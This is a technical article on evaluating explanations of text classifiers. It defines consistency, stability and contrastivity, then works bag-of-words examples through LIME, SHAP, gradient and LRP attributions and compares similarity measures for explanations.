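# Consistency and Contrastivity of Model Explanations: Do Similar Inputs Get Similar Explanations, and Do Explanations Tell Classes Apart?

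## Text classifiers, their explanations, and two properties to ask of them

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review as positive, negative or neutral, or an email as spam or not spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical parameters, and a person cannot read the reason for a decision from those numbers. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build explainers, which are procedures that take a model, an input and usually a class, and return an explanation. The explanation is most often an attribution, which gives each word a score for how much it counted for or against the class. Users can reasonably want explanations to be consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, and contrastive, meaning that an explanation shows why the model chose one class rather than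 another.

People want explanations because they can reveal faults in a classifier that its accuracy doesn't show. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the held-out test posts, yet the explanation for one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. But this kind of diagnosis is reliable only if the explanation is, and explanations are hard to check.

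### From words to a class

A classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, or embedding) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Out of the last layer comes one number per class, the class's score or logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. To get probabilities, the softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all classes:

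$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

An attribution explains one output at a time. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the task as finding, for an input with $N$ features and a target output $c$, the numbers $R_1^c, \dots, R_N^c$ that give each feature's contribution to the score $S_c$. The target class $c$ is often the predicted class but need not be, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*. For example, one can ask which words raised the negative score of a review that the model judged positive.

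A small linear bag-of-words model gives an example that can be checked by hand. The model ignores word order, has one weight for each word in each class, and adds up the weights of the words present. In the input "the acting is superb but the plot drags", only "superb", "but" and "drags" have nonzero weights.

| Target class | superb | but | drags | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
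| Negative | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The model predicts positive, but narrowly: the softmax gives 42% for positive, 35% for negative and 23% for neutral.

In a linear model these attributions are exact. Deleting "superb" lowers the positive score by 2.0, whatever other words are there. So if an explainer returns different numbers for the same question, or a test rates the numbers in the table poorly, the explainer or the test is wrong. The attributions explain scores, not probabilities, which behave differently because each class's probability depends on every class's score. Deleting "drags" raises the positive score by only 0.8, but it also lowers the negative score by 1.5, so the probability of positive rises from 42% to 77%.

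### The explainers

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each, and fits a small linear model to the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of words in the linear model so that a person can understand it, and they explain each class separately. Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same text can give different scores.

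SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's output as the payout. A word's attribution is how much the output changes when that word is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. The attributions sum to the difference between the output for this text and the expected output when no words are known. An exact calculation has to cover every subset of the words, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra word, so practical versions approximate it.

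That reference point matters even in a linear model. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value in such a model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If "but" appeared in half of all reviews, its contribution to the negative score would shrink from 0.3 to 0.15. To get the numbers in the table, we have to compare the review with a text that doesn't contain the words.

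Gradient methods use the network's internals. The gradient of the target class's score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. Input-times-gradient multiplies this rate by the input itself, just as practitioners multiply coefficients by feature values to interpret a linear model. For text, this gives a number for each coordinate of a word's vector, and the word's score is their sum. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how gradients can fail using the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat beyond $x = 1$. The gradient at 2 is therefore zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero even though it caused the entire change in output.

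Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline can be a zero vector in place of each word. In the example just given, the average gradient of one half is multiplied by a distance of 2, so $x$ gets the full 1. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They estimate that computing the attributions takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

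Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target class's score at the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units below it in proportion to their contributions. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, were the first to use LRP on text, with a network that sorted documents by topic. Summing the shares over the dimensions of each word vector gives one score per word. *FIND* (2020), a paper on debugging text classifiers, uses this procedure. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common form of LRP is identical to input-times-gradient in any network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs. On the bag-of-words model, with absent words as the baseline, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and LRP all reduce to weight times presence, as shown in the table above. LIME gives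 the same result if it fits the scores instead of the probabilities and is allowed to use all the words.

Attention weights come from the model itself. Many networks contain attention layers, which take a weighted average of the word vectors, but researchers disagree about whether a large weight marks an important word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights frequently failed to correlate with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and found that a weight's size was a noisy predictor of its effect, and that gradient-based rankings often did better. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the answer depends on how one defines explanation.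 They also showed that the alternative weights, where they could be found, did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Either way, a standard attention layer produces one set of weights for the whole decision, so one can't choose which class the weights should explain.

Two other kinds of explanation contain no word scores. A counterfactual edit is a small change to the text that makes the model predict another class. For instance, deleting "superb" from the example changes the scores to −1.0 for positive, 1.8 for negative and 0.3 for neutral, so the prediction flips to negative. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes an existing method that explains a document's classification by a set of words that would change it.

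A free-text explanation is one or more sentences of ordinary prose that a language model writes either with its prediction or afterwards. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish 41 kinds of metric for evaluating explanations, but found documented use of only two on free-text explanations. They think many of the others could be adapted.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A language model might explain the worked example with "Positive, because the reviewer admires the acting". Most readers would accept this explanation, even though "acting" has no weight in the classifier and replacing it with any other weightless word would leave every score unchanged. Conversely, a score of 0.3 towards negative for the word "but" is correct, though it looks odd.

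Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They consider it dangerous to conflate the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

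Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. Helping people do a task better doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was arbitrary. Robnik-Šikonja adds that an explanation can be correct when the prediction is wrong. The newsgroup explanation looked absurd because it accurately described an absurd classifier.

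Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses some detail. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space than keep finding counterexamples to each method.

Language models widen the gap, or at least make it easier to overlook. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human feedback may work against faithful self-explanation. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, reports a positive correlation between faithfulness and plausibility on two datasets, with GPT-4o judging plausibility. Its sample is too small to be reliable. According to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), existing tests compare a model's outputs only with one another, so they cannot show whether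 an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### Consistency and contrastivity as desiderata

Outside toy models and simulated data, researchers have no true explanation to compare against, so they list properties that a good explanation should have and test for those.

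*Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Sikonja and Bohanec, 2018) gives a much-used list of properties of explanations. According to Christoph Molnar's summary in his textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, the list includes consistency, which it calls stability, but not contrastivity. An explanation is stable if a slight variation in the input does not substantially change it, unless the variation also strongly changes the prediction. Molnar regards high stability as always desirable.

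In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) set out twelve "Co-12" properties of explanations. Six concern an explanation's content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (how understandable its features are). Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation, and context, coherence and controllability concern its user. They use "correctness" to mean faithfulness and "coherence" to mean plausibility. Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations, while "consistency" is mainly reserved for identical inputs. Contrastivity is the ability to answer "why not?" and "what if?" questions, which involve an outcome that occurred (the fact) and an alternative that did not (the foil). Of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major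 conferences between 2014 and 2020, the review found that one in three evaluated it only with anecdotal examples.

The 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues gathered evaluation metrics from 362 papers and sorted them into 41 kinds under seven desiderata: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Continuity remained a separate desideratum, but contrastivity became part of plausibility, on the grounds that people expect an explanation to be specific to the case. The worked example suggests that this understates its importance. "Superb" scores 2.0 for positive and −1.0 for negative because the model's weights differ, regardless of what people expect, and an explainer that gave it the same score for both classes would be wrong about the model. The review counts 19 sources for metrics of "neighborhood continuity" but only five for "output contrastivity".

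Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explainer that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. If "story" replaces "plot" in the example and also has no weight, the true attributions stay the same, so any change in an explainer's scores comes from the explainer. Passing such a consistency test is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than failing it is of unfaithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues give the extreme case of an explanation that names the same concept for every input, which is perfectly stable but gives almost no information about any particular decision. Contrastivity alone is just as easy to fake, since giving each class its own fixed list of random scores would tell the classes apart without using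 the model.

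## What "similar inputs, similar explanations" means

Researchers use "consistency" for at least four requirements, and an explainer can meet one while failing another. The least demanding is repeatability, which means that two runs on the same model and text should give the same scores. Input-times-gradient is always repeatable because it involves no randomness. LIME deletes words at random, so its scores vary between runs unless the user fixes the random seed. Nauta and colleagues found that authors usually discuss repeatability without measuring it, since it tends to follow from an explainer's design.

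Consistency in the sense of "similar inputs, similar explanations" compares a model's explanations of two different texts. Cross-model consistency compares two models' explanations of the same text. Robnik-Sikonja and Bohanec use "consistency" in this second sense, meaning that models that make the same predictions should get similar explanations. Nauta and colleagues describe a strict version, in which the two models give the same output for every possible input. Any repeatable explainer that looks only at inputs and outputs meets the strict version automatically, but explainers that use a network's internals may not. Their review cites a proof that for any classifier, one can build another with the same outputs on all the data but arbitrarily manipulated explanations.

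Two models can also agree on a whole test set and still reason differently. Suppose "superb" and "acting" always occur together in the test reviews. One linear model gives "superb" a weight of 2.0, and another gives each word a weight of 1.0. Their scores match on every test review, but their true attributions differ, so an explainer that gave both the same explanation would be wrong about at least one. This is a problem for what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A safer requirement, which Nauta and colleagues take from earlier work, is that networks trained from different random seeds should get the same explanations when they follow the same reasoning path. This is harder to test because someone has to establish that the networks reason the same way.

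*Agree to Disagree* (2021) argues for cross-model consistency on the practical ground that users don't expect explanations to change after a routine model update. It proposes measuring the change by how well a binary classifier can separate the old explanations from the new ones. But if the update changed what the model learned, the explanations should change too.

The fourth requirement concerns disagreement. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, call explanations consistent if contradictory predictions get different explanations. For two models $f_i$ and $f_j$ trained on the same task, and their explanations $\phi^{(i)}_x$ and $\phi^{(j)}_x$ of one input $x$, the rule is

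$$f_i(x) \neq f_j(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi^{(i)}_x \neq \phi^{(j)}_x$$

To test it, they train several image classifiers, each on a different part of the data, and compare the explanations for pairs of classifiers on the same image. Their score, ReCo, is higher when a single threshold on the distance between explanations better separates the pairs in which both classifiers are right from the pairs in which only one is.

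Whether the rule is reasonable depends on the target class. In the worked example, the bag-of-words model narrowly predicts positive. A second model that differs only in its weights for "drags", −0.9 for positive and 1.8 for negative, would predict negative, by 1.1 to 0.9. The two models' attributions for the positive class are (2.0, −0.2, −0.8) and (2.0, −0.2, −0.9), which are almost the same, as they should be. The explanations differ much only when each is for the class its own model predicted, because the second is then (−1.0, 0.3, 1.8).

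### Honegger's axioms

Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, turned several of these ideas into axioms. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be two inputs, $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$ their explanations, and $d$ a distance. The identity axiom is repeatability:

$$d(x_a, x_b) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d(\varepsilon_a, \varepsilon_b) = 0$$

The separability axiom requires different inputs to have different explanations:

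$$d(x_a, x_b) \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d(\varepsilon_a, \varepsilon_b) > 0$$

The stability axiom requires similar inputs to have similar explanations, and it has two versions. In the version for models that predict a number, such as a house price, Honegger makes two lists for each input $j$. The first gives the distances from that input to all the others, counting the prediction as part of the input. The second gives the distances from its explanation to all the other explanations. The rank correlation $\rho_j$ between the two lists must be positive. The correlation is 1 if the nearest input has the nearest explanation, the second nearest input has the second nearest explanation, and so on.

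For a classifier, a clustering algorithm sorts the explanations into as many clusters as there are classes. Write $p(x)$ for the predicted class and $c(\varepsilon)$ for the cluster of an explanation. Inputs with the same predicted class $\lambda_i$ must then have explanations in the same cluster $C_i$:

$$p(x_a) = p(x_b) = \lambda_i \;\Rightarrow\; c(\varepsilon_a) = c(\varepsilon_b) = C_i$$

This version measures something closer to how well explanations group by predicted class, and it no longer considers whether the inputs are similar. One positive review may praise "superb" acting and another a "hilarious" script. The two texts may have no important words in common, and neither may their correct attributions, yet the axiom puts them in one cluster. An explainer could satisfy the axiom perfectly by returning one fixed list of scores per class.

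More basically, even a perfect explainer can violate separability. Replacing "plot" with "story" in the example changes the input but not the true attributions, so a perfect explainer would give both inputs the same explanation. Honegger recognised this and gave a similar case of two card transactions that differ only in the weather, where the same explanation is "the correct behaviour". The axiom therefore applies only if the model has no more degrees of freedom than its prediction function needs.

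Text classifiers are unlikely to meet that condition exactly, and they ignore fewer words than one might expect. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) examined SHAP scores for a neural sentiment classifier and found that the scores of stop words such as "for" lay between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time. So swapping one stop word for another may well change the true attributions a little, and a tester who wants a word that the model ignores has to check that the model's scores don't change.

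Honegger tested LIME and SHAP on a model of house prices near Seattle, with 5,355 test houses. LIME failed the identity test every time, while SHAP always passed. On stability, the mean rank correlation was 0.49 for LIME and 0.70 for SHAP. On 218,115 machine readings, where the classes were "no failure" and four kinds of component failure, LIME gave duplicate explanations for 22,163 different readings and SHAP for 312. These counts are hard to interpret because some of the duplicates may be correct. The classifier was an ensemble of decision trees, which treats two readings alike if they fall on the same side of every split.

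The same data show how an average can mislead. LIME satisfied the stability axiom slightly more often than SHAP (99.92% versus 99.85%). But that average mostly reflects the "no failure" readings, which far outnumbered the others, and SHAP's explanations matched the classes better for all four kinds of failure.

### How fast an explanation may change

The most influential definition avoids clusters and rankings. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. For an explainer $e$ and an input $x$, they look for the largest ratio within a distance $\epsilon$:

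$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

The ratio estimates a local Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply a function can change near a point. It is restricted to a neighbourhood because very different inputs need not have similar explanations. For discrete inputs, where tiny changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over the test-set examples within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Later work adapts the ratio to edited texts.

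They found large ratios for most of the explainers they tried. In one case, they altered a photograph so slightly that the classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, and the gradient-based explanation changed markedly. Explainers that perturb the input, such as LIME, did worse than those that use gradients.

LIME may have done poorly partly because its explanations vary between runs on the same text. If two runs on an identical text give scores that differ by 0.05, the difference between explanations stays near 0.05 however close the two inputs are. Dividing that by an input distance of 0.001 gives a ratio of about 50, and the ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach each other. A high ratio for a randomised explainer is therefore ambiguous until someone measures how much its explanations vary on the same input.

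The ratio also has no natural scale. Multiplying all of an explainer's scores by ten multiplies the ratio by ten without adding any information to the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that no single value is ideal and use the ratio only to compare methods. This comparison is fair only if the methods' scores are on comparable scales.

A maximum measures the worst case, which may be rare. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an explainer's "astuteness" as the probability that two nearby inputs get explanations that differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. An explainer that gives very different explanations for one nearby pair among thousands would score well on astuteness but badly on the maximum.

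### When the model itself changes abruptly

All these definitions face the objection that a consistency test can penalise an explainer for being correct. If a model's behaviour changes sharply between two similar inputs, a faithful explanation should change sharply too. Zhou and colleagues hold that robustness generally conflicts with correctness. In their example, a decision tree splits at 3, so the inputs 2.99 and 3.01 follow different branches and the model may use entirely different features for each.

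Many small edits to a text should change the explanation. Inserting "not" before "superb" adds only one word, but a good sentiment classifier should then count "superb" against the positive class. An explainer that gave "superb" the same score before and after the edit would be wrong, even though it would look stable.

Several papers give the objection a more formal basis. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that if arbitrarily small changes to an input can make the model's output jump by arbitrarily large amounts, no locally faithful explainer can be stable there. The smallest change to a text is a character or a word, so for text classifiers the theorem holds only by analogy. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a bound for two explainers: SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of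 the input, and C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs. Both have a Lipschitz constant of

$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the size of the model's steepest gradient and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model is twice as steep, the guarantee is half as good. Doubling the noise restores it, but the explanation then describes the model's average behaviour over a wider region and says less about the particular input. Khan and colleagues reach the matching positive result, that locally smooth models lend themselves to locally robust explanations.

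So a bad stability score may reflect the model. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes two neighbouring inputs whose explanations differ only because the classifier's decision boundary bends between them, and argues that the score in that case only describes the boundary.

The usual reply is to demand similar explanations only where the model behaves alike. Nauta and colleagues build this into their definition, which covers small variations in the input "for which the model response is nearly identical", and they advise checking that the output is unchanged before comparing explanations. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, put the condition into the formula. They restrict the neighbourhood of $x$ to the data points within a radius $r$ that get the same prediction:

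$$\mathcal{N}_r = \{z : \rho(x, z) \le r,\; f(x) = f(z)\}$$

Here $\rho$ is a distance between inputs. Max sensitivity is the largest distance between the explanation of $x$ and that of any $z$ in this neighbourhood, and average sensitivity is the mean of these distances. Neither measure divides by the distance between the inputs, so they don't become extremely large when two inputs are nearly identical.

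Requiring the same prediction excludes the decision tree and "not" examples from the test, provided that their predictions differ. But for a classifier, "the same prediction" may mean only the same class. Deleting "drags" from the example leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the model much more confident, and the true attributions change because a word that affected the prediction is gone. A sensible test therefore checks whether the scores or probabilities of all the classes match within a tolerance.

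Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "prediction assumption" for the premise that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. This assumption can fail even in a small model, and even when the scores are equal. Suppose a model's positive score for a review is the larger of two cues, praise for the acting and praise for the script. In one review the acting cue is 2.0 and the script cue is 1.9, so the score is 2.0. Replacing one word with a synonym lowers the acting cue to 1.8, and the score becomes 1.9. The input and the output have barely changed, but the score now comes from the script cue instead of the acting cue.

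With zero as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns all of the 2.0 to acting in the first review and all of the 1.9 to script in the second. SHAP assigns 1.05 to acting and 0.95 to script in the first review, and 0.90 to acting and 1.00 to script in the second. Integrated gradients would fail a consistency test here and SHAP would pass, although both are computed exactly as defined. A failed test is therefore strong evidence against an explainer only if we have some reason to think the model didn't switch between cues.

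How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised the objection themselves, using the example of an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. Someone debugging the model needs an exact trace from output to input, so the noisy pixels belong in the explanation. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon the model predicts needs the features it uses reliably, and for that purpose they would require the explainer to be even more robust than the model. With such an explainer, however, users may never learn that the model is erratic. Seeing a model's flaws can be useful, as with the classifier that relied on the word "Posting" to recognise atheist newsgroups.

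Some authors still treat robustness as a route to faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that without robustness, several rival interpretations of the same behaviour can coexist, and that robust ones should reveal what they have in common. It concedes that stability may vary with the criterion of faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) gives this view some support, citing work in which averaging explanations over the surrounding region made them more stable and more faithful. That can happen when the raw explanation contains noise that has little to do with the model's behaviour. The paper regards the loss of stability as inevitable when the model itself is too sensitive, and considers instability under a robust model more interesting.

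### How far apart are two texts?

Every definition of consistency needs a distance between inputs and a distance between explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that robustness measures are hard to apply to text because it is discrete. One can add a little noise to every pixel of an image, but one can't change the word "superb" by an arbitrarily small amount, only replace it with another word such as "excellent".

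Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. It is easy to compute and check, but it does not account for meaning. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" counts as one edit, and so does replacing it with "dreadful".

Sentence embeddings take meaning into account. A separate neural network turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. Faults in that network affect the result. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, replaced words in people's descriptions of medical symptoms and checked the results with an embedding model. In one text, "pain relievers" became "agony relievers" and "don't seem to help much" became "don't appears to aiding much". Edited texts from the same round of the experiment still had average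 similarities of 0.84 to 0.94, depending on the set-up. Two texts can therefore have similar embeddings even when a reader would find one of them strange, and that text may be unusual for the classifier too.

The distance can also come from the classifier under study. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, summarise three ratios from earlier work. Each divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in something else: the input (relative input stability), the network's internal activations (relative representation stability) or its class scores (relative output stability). The last two partly answer the objection about abrupt models. If "not" causes a large change in the activations, the denominator is large too, and the explainer may change its scores without penalty. Some tests on whole datasets also compare activations.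 But texts that people consider equivalent may produce very different activations, and the ratio can then be low even when the explanations differ in ways users would find baffling.

### How far apart are two explanations?

Suppose that "excellent" replaces "superb" in the example and that its weight for positive is 1.9. The attributions for the positive class change from (2.0, −0.2, −0.8) to (1.9, −0.2, −0.8). Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products of matching scores by the lengths of the two lists, taken as vectors:

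$$\frac{2.0 \times 1.9 + 0.2^2 + 0.8^2}{\sqrt{4.68}\,\sqrt{4.29}} = \frac{4.48}{4.4808} \approx 0.9998$$

Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores, so doubling all of them doesn't change it. Pearson correlation ignores size too, but it also ignores a constant added to every score, because it first subtracts the mean of each list. That can be a mistake with attributions. For example, adding 1 to each of the original scores gives (3.0, 0.8, 0.2), which has a Pearson correlation of exactly 1 with the original, even though "but" and "drags" now count for the positive class instead of against it.

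Other measures use only the order of the words. Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and Kendall's compares the number of word pairs that are in the same order in both lists with the number in opposite orders. Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ most important words that the two explanations have in common. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of the overlap at every depth, from the top word down. A parameter $p$ between 0 and 1 sets the weights, with lower values giving more weight to the top of the list.

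All of these measures would rate the two explanations as identical or nearly identical if the score for "excellent" were matched with the score for "superb". But a word-by-word comparison would show that one important word is missing and another has been added, which is known as the alignment problem. The table shows its effect, leaving out words that have no weight in either text. The correlations use the signed scores, with a zero for the missing word, and the overlap measures rank the words by the absolute value of their scores.

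| Measure | "excellent" paired with "superb" | Treated as unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.9998 | 0.15 |
| Pearson | above 0.9999 | 0.11 |
| Spearman | 1 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | 1 | 0.67 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 1 | 0.59 |

The explainer is the same in both columns and returns the model's exact weights, but the similarity can still be anywhere from 0 to 1. Spearman and Kendall are fairly high in the second column only because the missing word's zero happens to rank just below the top score.

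Pairing words by position works when every edit replaces one word with one other. It fails after an insertion or deletion unless the program tracks which word went where, and it fails completely for a free paraphrase, whose words may not correspond to particular words in the original. Comparing only the words that both texts share avoids this problem, but in the example it would discard the most important word. Burger and colleagues keep missing words in some of their measures and add a penalty for each. For Spearman's footrule, which sums how far each word has moved, the penalty is half the length of the list.

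In one of their examples, a patient writes about having heartburn and vomiting "a lot". After "lot" is replaced with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked", LIME ranks "puked" third with a score of 0.34. It had ranked "vomit" third with a score of 0.35. A reader would say that this part of the explanation hadn't changed, but a measure that matches exact words counts it as a loss.

Explanations of different images are also hard to align, since the same object can appear in different places. Fel and colleagues therefore compare only explanations of the same image under different models. This avoids the alignment problem, but it does not test whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

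### The measure can decide the verdict

Burger and colleagues tested how much the choice of similarity measure affects conclusions about an explainer. They used LIME to explain how a small language model, DistilBERT, classified tweets averaging 11 words and symptom descriptions averaging 29. A program replaced words with near-synonyms while keeping the predicted class, and it succeeded if the similarity between the old and new explanations fell to a set threshold. They ran it on batches of 50 texts with nine similarity measures. With a threshold of 50%, the success rates were as follows.

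| Similarity measure | Tweets | Symptom descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 100% | 100% |
| Jaccard (shared words divided by all words) | 88% | 98% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 92% |
| Kendall, weighted | 74% | 72% |
| Spearman's footrule, weighted | 43% | 60% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 40% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 29% | 20% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 7% | 8% |
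| Jaccard, weighted | 0% | 2% |

LIME's measured stability on these texts ranges from very low to almost perfect, depending on the similarity measure. The weighted versions count each word in proportion to its score in the original explanation. Often one word, such as "heartburn", has most of the weight, so weighted Jaccard hardly falls unless that word drops out. The rates for rank-biased overlap also follow from its formula. If the top two words swap places and nothing else changes, the similarity falls by $1 - p$. At $p = 0.5$ that swap alone is enough to reach the threshold, while at $p = 0.9$ it lowers the similarity by only 0.1.

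The finding that Kendall's measure is too sensitive to use applies to a stricter version of it, and the standard measure might do better. The standard measure counts pairs of words that appear in opposite orders in the two lists, while the paper's formula counts the positions at which the lists have different words. If one word in a list of 20 moves from the bottom to the top, every other word shifts down one place, so all 20 positions differ, but only 19 of the 190 pairs change order.

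Burger and colleagues recommend rank-biased overlap as a reasonable balance, though users have to choose $p$. They also warn that LIME's randomness can lower the similarity to about 70% on some datasets. Any such study could control for this by explaining the unchanged text twice and reporting the similarity between those two explanations next to the similarity for the edited text. The study used one explainer, one model and small batches, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings. The finding that the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion is much more likely to hold, since it follows partly from the formulas.

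### Near-tied scores

Rank correlation can also drop sharply when small errors reorder words that have the same true score. In the worked example, "superb" and "drags" both score 0.1 for the neutral class and "but" scores 0.2. Suppose an explainer makes errors of about 0.01, and returns 0.11 for "superb" and 0.10 for "drags" on one run and the reverse on the next. Spearman's correlation between the runs falls to 0.5 because the two words swap places, while the cosine similarity is still 0.998.

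Conti and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a feature ranking can be trusted. They run an explainer many times on one input, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and measure the distance between the distributions of any two features. The distance is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart.

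For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that lie $\Delta$ apart, the distance is

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives a distance of 0.55, a gap of two gives 0.81 and a gap of four gives 0.98. The order of two words is therefore reliable only if their scores differ by several times the explainer's random error.

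Conti and colleagues took 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets and ran each explainer 50 times on every input. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's $k$ was at least as large as LIME's on 74% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores hardly varied between runs, so even small differences between features were reliable. These experiments test repeatability, since the input never changes, but they also limit what a consistency test can show. If only the top three positions are stable when the text stays the same, a change in the fourth position after an edit is not evidence that the edit caused it.

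Longer texts are likely to make the problem worse. In simulations with true scores between 0 and 0.4, Conti and colleagues found that $k$ fell as the number of features grew, because more scores had to fit into the same range. A review of several hundred words has many words with scores close to zero, and a correlation over the whole ranking would mostly compare those words with each other.

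## Testing consistency across the examples of a dataset

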